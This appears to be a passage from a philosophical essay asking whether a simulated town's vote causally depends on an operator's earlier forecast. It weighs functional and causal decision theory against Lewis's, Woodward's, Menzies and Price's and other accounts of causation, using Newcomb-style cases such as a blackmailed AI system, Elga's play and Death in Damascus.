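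Soares replies that anyone who can make binding commitments should commit now to following FDT in every problem that begins in the future, and that even followers of CDT should agree. He says he has made stronger commitments, which also cover problems that began in his past. He considers it a failure of will, like breaking a New Year's resolution, if someone looking at two full boxes feels unable to leave the extra $1,000. A person who breaks her diet today can expect her future selves, who reason much as she does, to break it too.

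A diet is a poor comparison for the town's vote, because a dieter's future selves have yet to choose. The vote in year ten has only one counterpart, the operator's forecast, which she finished before any of the townspeople had a thought. Most policies are worth keeping partly because the same situation will come up again, but the town will never face another operator. The townspeople still have an answer to work out, so something remains of the policy. It covers only a single vote, though, so adopting a policy of keeping is now the same as voting to Keep.

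Soares gives an example of what goes wrong for people who limit their commitments to the future. As in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, a researcher releases a virus only if he is confident that his victim would pay. Here the victim is a wealthy AI system that can avoid $150 million of damage by paying $100 million. It gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse, but only after the researcher has taken its source code. Under CDT it gains nothing by rewriting itself, because the researcher is already working from the old code, so he releases the virus and the system pays. A system that follows FDT would refuse without rewriting itself.

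Most people would probably rather be the system that refuses. But that system exists whether or not the researcher releases the virus, and refusing protects its $100 million, whereas the townspeople have to give something up for an existence they already have. Soares also concedes that no argument could persuade someone who truly follows CDT to use another theory in problems that began in her past, and the town's problem began before any of its people existed.

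## Whether the dependence is causal

If the operator would have left the town unrun had its procedure yielded Keep, then the town's running depends on the procedure's answer, and one might call that dependence causal. Yudkowsky and Soares use causal language when they introduce functional decision theory (FDT), whose followers ask "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" Later they use "causal" only for a special case of subjunctive dependence.

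Whether the dependence is causal matters because followers of causal decision theory (CDT) hold fixed whatever they cannot causally affect. If the vote in year ten caused the operator to start the machine, they would have a reason to Pay. Under the main philosophical accounts of causation, the vote does not cause this. The reasons differ between accounts, and some allow for a looser sort of influence more than others do.

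### If the town had voted to Keep

On David Lewis's account of causation, in the simplest cases, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose the town votes to Pay, and ask what would have happened if it had voted to Keep. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out the standard way of answering, which also comes from Lewis. History goes exactly as it did until shortly before the vote. Then a small event, which Lewis called a miracle, breaks the laws of nature and changes just enough for the vote to come out as Keep. The operator started the machine ten years before this miracle, so the town would have been running anyway, and the vote did not cause it to run.

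This matches how people normally speak. Schwarz imagines an ordinary box that a fallible predictor has left empty, and asks what would happen if you took only that box. By the normal rules of English, you would get an empty box. The townspeople would similarly say that if they kept, they would have 100 instead of 70.

The miracle looks odd in a computer, however, because if the town's code leads to Pay, a vote to Keep would be a malfunction, such as a stray particle flipping a bit in memory. A defender of FDT can object that the townspeople want to know what would have happened if their reasoning had led to Keep, not if the computer had malfunctioned. The objection is fair, but it is about the townspeople's reasoning and doesn't support calling the vote a cause.

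Other philosophers, including Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr, hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. On their view, if the universe is deterministic and the town had voted differently, all of earlier history would have differed too. This helps FDT very little because, as Kment notes, the differences might be tiny. A few atoms in a slightly different arrangement long ago could lead to the same flipped bit in year ten without changing the code on the disk or the forecast in the operator's notes.

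Neither view is a safe guide to decisions in a deterministic world. Kment discusses Arif Ahmed's bet, in which an agent who is confident that a certain deterministic law holds can either assert or deny it, and gains 1 if she speaks truly. She should surely assert it, at least in the simplest version of the case. But suppose she does and the law holds. On Lewis's view, if she had denied it, the past would have been the same and a miracle would have broken the law, so her denial would have been true. A causal decision theorist who relies on Lewis's view can therefore never rate asserting the law above denying it. Kment constructs a similar counterexample to the view that the past would have been different.

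A counterfactual test for causation may also be circular, because people seem to use their beliefs about causes to work out what would have happened. Kment adapts an example from Dorothy Edgington in which you turn down lottery ticket 17, watch a random draw on television, and see 17 win. It seems true that you would have won if you had bought the ticket. That assumes 17 would still have come up, although the draw took place after you declined, and the natural reason to assume this is that buying a ticket doesn't affect the draw. Similarly, anyone who already thinks the vote influenced the operator will let the operator's decision vary with the vote, so a counterfactual test will not change that person's mind.

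### Reading the conditional backwards

Schwarz credits Terence Horgan with pointing out another way to read such conditionals, called backtracking, which reasons from a choice back to whatever would have led to it. On this reading, if the town had kept, its code would have been different, the operator would have seen the difference, and nobody would have run the town. Schwarz accepts that this reading can become available if a predictor is highly reliable, but he finds the ordinary reading much more natural when the predictor is less reliable.

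Even if the backtracking conditional is true, it doesn't show that the vote caused anything. If the streets had been wet this morning, it would have rained overnight, yet wet streets do not cause the previous night's rain. Backtracking conditionals typically run from an effect to its cause, and the vote is presumably an effect of the code.

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a philosophical play in one act, shows why people in different positions may not accept the same conditionals. Professor Evidentia, who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), wants to minimise the total number of electric shocks that her visitor, Ms Neutra, receives. Last week, a device predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra today, and gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that Evidentia would refrain. Evidentia reasons that if she shocks Neutra now, the total will almost certainly be one, and if she refrains,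 it will almost certainly be twenty.

Elga suggests calling these conditionals "Horgan conditionals". Neutra, who remembers that nothing happened to her last week, objects that the conditionals are not both true. Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because learning what happened last week would make today's shock pointless whatever she learned.

The townspeople are in Neutra's position, since they know that their town is running. They can still say that if the town had been the kind that keeps, the operator would probably not have run it. But that conditional describes a town with different code, and they need a further reason to let it guide their vote. Horgan himself later preferred an argument for taking one box that doesn't use these conditionals.

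### Changing the vote and changing the code

Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward explain causation by asking what someone could alter, rather than what would have happened. Roughly, on their accounts, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, provided the intervention does not affect the second by some other route.

A causal graph of the town has four nodes, and the arrows run like this:

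- Code → Forecast, because the operator reads the code.
- Forecast → Running, because she starts the machine if she forecasts Pay.
- Running → Vote, because nobody votes in a town that isn't running.
- Code → Vote, because the code determines how the inhabitants argue and decide.

In this example, a town would Pay, and the operator forecasts this correctly. Each row below shows what follows if someone interferes at a different point.

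| What someone changes | Forecast | Does the town run? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pay | Yes | Pay |
| The vote itself, in year ten | Pay | Yes | Keep |
| The code, after the forecast | Pay | Yes | Keep |
| The code, before the forecast | Keep, 99 times in 100 | No, 99 times in 100 | None, unless the operator errs |
| The forecast alone | Keep | No | None |

Only the last two changes stop the town from running, and both happen before it starts. Editing the code before the forecast also changes the vote, but it isn't an intervention on the vote, because it affects the machine through the forecast. So the code and the forecast cause the town to run, but the vote doesn't.

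Yudkowsky and Soares object to tests that change an act without changing what produces it. They compare this to imagining a calculator that works properly but shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. The comparison is apt, but a test of causes has to break the normal connection between an act and what produces it. To find out whether a thermostat's dial heats a room or merely displays the temperature, one turns the dial by hand and ignores whatever usually moves it.

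FDT's own graph also has no arrow from the vote to the forecast, since its arrows run from the procedure's output to both. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference between FDT and CDT in terms of types and tokens. A type is general, like the letter "e", and a token is a particular instance, like the first "e" in this sentence. CDT intervenes on one token, the present act, while FDT intervenes on the type of which the vote and the forecast are both instances.

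The output might still be a cause, even if the vote is not. Woodward's account makes this doubtful, because no one could intervene on what a fixed function yields. This is also why supposing a different output gives FDT so much trouble. Woodward discussed a similar case in physics, where the stability of the planets' orbits seems to depend on space having three dimensions, and one can calculate what would happen with four. He thought the calculation explains something about the orbits without giving a cause, because changing the number of dimensions is not an intervention that makes sense. The output of the town's procedure could likewise explain both the forecast and the vote without causing them.

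### The loop between running and voting

An arrow from Vote back to Running would create a loop, since the running is already a cause of the vote. In Newcomb's original puzzle, an arrow from the choice back to the opaque box would not create one, because the agent cannot see what is in the box and so is not influenced by it. With transparent boxes it could, since the contents affect what she sees and perhaps what she does. In the town, the running influences the vote even more strongly, because without it there is no one to vote.

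Pearl's standard causal graphs exclude loops by rule, which doesn't prove that loops are impossible. A better objection is that the loop would explain too little. Suppose that the machine runs if and only if the town votes to Pay, and that nothing else affects whether it runs. Two histories are consistent with this. In one, the machine runs and the town votes to Pay. In the other, the machine never runs and nobody votes. Nothing in the loop determines which history happens, so the vote would cause the machine to run without explaining why the town exists at all.

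The actual story has no such gap, because the code determines how the inhabitants would vote even if the operator leaves the machine off. FDT avoids the loop for the same reason. In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for the transparent boxes, the prediction determines which of the procedure's answers controls the act, the one for a full box or the one for an empty box. The prediction depends on the procedure, and no arrow leads back from the act.

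### Whether existence can be a means

Peter Menzies and Huw Price's account of causation seems more favourable to paying. On their view, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. If paying were an effective way for a town to get itself run, paying would cause the run, whichever came first.

Menzies and Price's account leaves Newcomb's original puzzle unsettled. They judge whether a means is effective by the probability of the result, supposing that the agent's act begins with her own free decision. A two-boxer can say that a decision that truly began with the agent would have no connection with an earlier prediction, so taking one box is useless as a means to the million. A one-boxer can answer that the predictor has an excellent record with decisions that people made as freely as any others. If so, taking one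 box looks like a very effective way to become rich, and on this account it would cause the million to be there.

That reply is much less convincing for the town. People use a means to get something they may otherwise lack, and a man who is already home cannot take a train as a means of getting there. Someone who already exists can act to stay in existence, for example by eating. But the operator does not switch off towns that keep, so paying doesn't prolong anybody's life.

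Menzies and Price don't require that the person concerned be able to use the means herself. Earthquakes have effects although no one can produce them at will. So one might look for someone else who could use the town's vote to get the town run. A colleague of the operator might not know whether the machine is on, but she has no vote. If she found a way to control the result from outside, she would cut its connection with the code, and so with the forecast. A programmer who is writing the code before the operator sees it has an effective means, which is to write inhabitants who will Pay. But her writing comes before the running and causes it in the ordinary way.

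So everyone who can choose the town's vote already knows that the town ran. A townsperson who thought she might be inside the forecast would be an exception, but she would be hoping to bring about a later event.

### What passes from the code to the vote

The philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe developed another family of accounts, which tie causation to physical processes that carry energy, momentum or something similar. A thrown stone, for example, carries momentum to a window. Nothing of this sort travels from the vote in year ten to the operator before year one. The forecast and the vote are related because both come from the town's code.

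If two events are correlated only because they have a common cause, someone who knows all about the cause learns nothing more about one event from the other. An inspector who has read the town's code and knows that it leads to Pay will put the chance that the operator ran it at 99%. If she then hears that a stray particle will flip the recorded vote, she has no reason to change that figure.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that subjunctive dependence always comes from common causes. Two calculators on Earth probably share many causes. But a calculator built on the far side of the universe, by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently, would still give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 as one on Earth. Two species might likewise arrive independently at the same decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mathematical structure might explain the agreement without causing it, and they take no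 position on what kind of thing such a structure is.

The example shows that two systems can agree without a common cause, but a forecaster has to know that they agree. The operator who bases her forecast on a second town, written by a stranger, may have compared the two codes and found the same voting procedure in both. In that case, the first town's code influenced her when she read it. If she picked the second town without looking at the first, she was lucky and has no good reason to expect her next forecast to be right. A forecaster who is accurate by more than luck therefore seems to need some causal route from the code, or from whatever produced it, to the forecast.

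### Control without causation

Some philosophers have looked for a word weaker than "cause" but stronger than "correlate". John Leslie wrote of quasi-causation in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw* (1991). The title refers to someone with an exact double far away. If she throws a stone and kills a bird, her double does the same, so she can ensure two deaths with one throw. She has no effect on the second bird, but she can be as confident that it will die as she is about the first.

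Others speak of acausal control. Soares and Levinstein come close to this when they discuss two prisoners who are psychological twins in separate rooms. They say that each prisoner controls what her own algorithm yields, and therefore what her twin's yields, because the algorithm is the same. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the twins get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. For perfect twins, only the first two outcomes can occur, and it would be strange for a prisoner who knew this to defect in the hope of $1,001,000.

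The case for control is strong here, and it is consistent with physics because neither twin needs to send the other a signal. But the word "control" suggests that one twin is in charge of the other, which cannot be right when their positions are exactly alike. It seems more accurate to say that the same procedure determines what both twins do, as the same sum determines what two calculators display. Each run of the procedure affects only later events, such as the operator starting the machine or the townspeople handing over 30.

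It also becomes unclear whether the townspeople had any part in getting themselves run. The operator's calculation caused the town to run, if it was close enough to theirs to count as the same procedure. A townsperson has a childhood, friends and a favourite walk, all of which the operator may have left out of the calculation. The townsperson can say "we caused the town to run" only if "we" means the procedure, and she probably means more than that when she wonders whether to give up part of her life.

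The twins also differ from the town in that neither prisoner knows what the other has done. Leslie's stone thrower could lose her confidence in the second death by deciding not to throw, but the townspeople would still know that they exist if they decided to Keep. So even if quasi-causes are real, paying does not look like one to the townspeople. Soares and Levinstein say that subjunctive dependence is "not time-sensitive", and that a prediction might come before the agent's birth. That answers the worry about dates, but someone can be unable to influence a fact because they already know it, whatever its date.

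### Whether FDT is a kind of CDT

A popular version of CDT judges an act by what would be the case if the agent performed it, without referring to causes. Schwarz observes that, for much of their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept this definition and to disagree only about what would be the case. They appear to say that if you took one box, you would get the million. If they mean that, he argues, FDT is a special case of CDT as several leading defenders of CDT, including Joyce, understand it. "Causal decision theory" would then be a poor name, since the conditionals would no longer depend on what the act causes. Schwarz notes that John Collins has made essentially the same point.

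Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT "a cousin of CDT", and there is a precedent for a causal decision theory that recommends taking one box. Soares and Levinstein cite Wolfgang Spohn, who defended a "very non-standard" version in 2012. His model includes the state of mind that leads to the agent's act and lets the prediction depend on that state.

FDT most resembles CDT in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent who supposes that her procedure yields "one box" imagines herself taking one box and getting a million, so she could equally say she is imagining what would happen if she took one box. The same isn't true of the town, because supposing that its procedure yields Keep mostly means imagining that nobody keeps anything. Schwarz uses the same kind of argument about blackmail to show that FDT can't be a special case of CDT after all. Spohn's version doesn't fit the town either, because the inhabitants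 had no state of mind when the operator made her forecast.

Redescribing FDT as CDT applied to a larger act leaves open whether the dependence is causal. A defender of FDT might give this description, saying that the townspeople's real act is to settle the output of their procedure. To apply CDT to that act, we need to know what it causes, and that depends on whether a mathematical fact can be a cause. FDT is no worse off than CDT in requiring agents to imagine acts they will never perform, since a CDT agent in a deterministic world has to do this too.

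### What to hold fixed

Much of this dispute is about the word "cause". If everyone agreed to say that the procedure "causes" the forecast, in a broad sense that covers mathematical dependence, people who favour Keep would point out that the vote does not cause the running in the narrow sense. They would ask why the broad sense should matter to someone deciding how to vote. People who favour Pay could give up the word and still say that the townspeople should let the forecast vary when they compare their options.

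Kment gives an independent reason for thinking that what one should choose does not depend on whether the dependence is called causal. You and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of you presses. Once one press has registered, the other button does nothing. You know that Mary will press hers this evening. If you press first, you will cause the improvement, but it will happen whatever you do, so if you care only about the improvement, pressing is no better than not pressing. Similarly, suppose an assistant starts every town that the operator does not start. A forecast of Pay would still cause the operator to turn on the machine, but the town would have run anyway, so even under FDT, its inhabitants should Keep.

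The practical question is which facts to hold fixed. Ahmed devised a bet that makes "everything in the past" a hard answer to defend. An agent who is certain of determinism may raise her arm or keep it down. Either choice is a bet that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, made it inevitable that she would keep it down.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
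| She raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| She keeps it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm is $9 better in each column, and she can't affect yesterday or the laws, so according to the usual versions of CDT, she should raise it. But the claim is true if she keeps her arm down and false if she raises it, so she wins $1 by keeping it down and loses $1 by raising it. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down, which seems clearly right. The town could literally face such a bet, because its past includes a code that, barring faults, leads to exactly one vote.

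Kment's explanation of the bet counts against Pay, although the bet might seem to support it by showing that a sensible person sometimes lets her view of the past vary with her choice. He thinks an agent should hold fixed any fact that she is certain her decision does not causally affect. The agent in the bet is certain that raising her arm would mean the past had not ruled it out, and she holds that connection fixed. She doesn't know which past she has, so she can let the past vary.

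The townspeople, however, know that the operator started the machine and that their vote did not cause her to. Under Kment's rule they hold her decision fixed and compare 70 with 100. His full theory combines EDT and CDT. An agent should follow EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, follow CDT on the assumption that they don't, and weight the two results by how likely she thinks each assumption is. In some versions of Newcomb's problem this disagrees with orthodox CDT. With a fallible operator, though, EDT and CDT both favour Keep in a town that knows it is running, so the weights make no difference. A perfect operator would be harder to handle, because Kment also asks the agent to assume that each option is compatible with the facts she can't affect, and Keep would be incompatible with them.

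Soares and Levinstein describe a case that is harder for CDT. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down the city where he will look, and he predicts perfectly whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin to decide for her, which would give her an even chance of escaping. On standard forms of CDT, the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. But CDT holds Death's location fixed when comparing the two cities, so at least one of them is always worth $500 or more. If she follows CDT, she therefore declines the coin and dies.

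This is a strong argument for letting Death's location vary with her choice, but it depends on her not knowing where he will be. If Death were only a nearly perfect predictor and she had read "Aleppo" in his appointment book, she would have an excellent reason to stay in Damascus, and his record with other travellers would not weaken it. The townspeople have in effect read the book. A defender of FDT who argues from the coin to Pay must therefore also claim that they should set aside what they have read, and that claim does not follow from any account of causation.

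Intuition doesn't help much in choosing what to hold fixed. In another scene of Elga's play, Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets that predict whether people will touch them. If an outlet predicted that he would touch it, he gets a shock for touching it and a worse one for not touching it. If it predicted that he wouldn't, he hears a pleasant tune if he touches it and gets nothing otherwise. Touching is better whichever prediction was made, but he gets shocked every time. Elga thinks this situation and Evidentia's differ only superficially, yet Causey looks foolish for holding the prediction fixed and Evidentia looks cruel for letting last week's events vary. Elga concludes that our intuitions about at least one of the situations must be mistaken.

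A programmer could also create a town that pays without settling whether the dependence is causal. Schwarz suggests that someone who wanted to build successful agents could change what they care about and leave their decision theory alone. Under CDT, an agent with enough pride will refuse a blackmailer, and one who cares about her twin will cooperate with her. A programmer who wanted the operator to run her town could write inhabitants who feel bound to repay whoever started them. If that feeling lowered the value of Keep by 40, to 60, they would Pay under CDT, because Pay would still be worth 70. The operator could see this in their code, and every step from the programmer to the running town would be causal in the ordinary sense.
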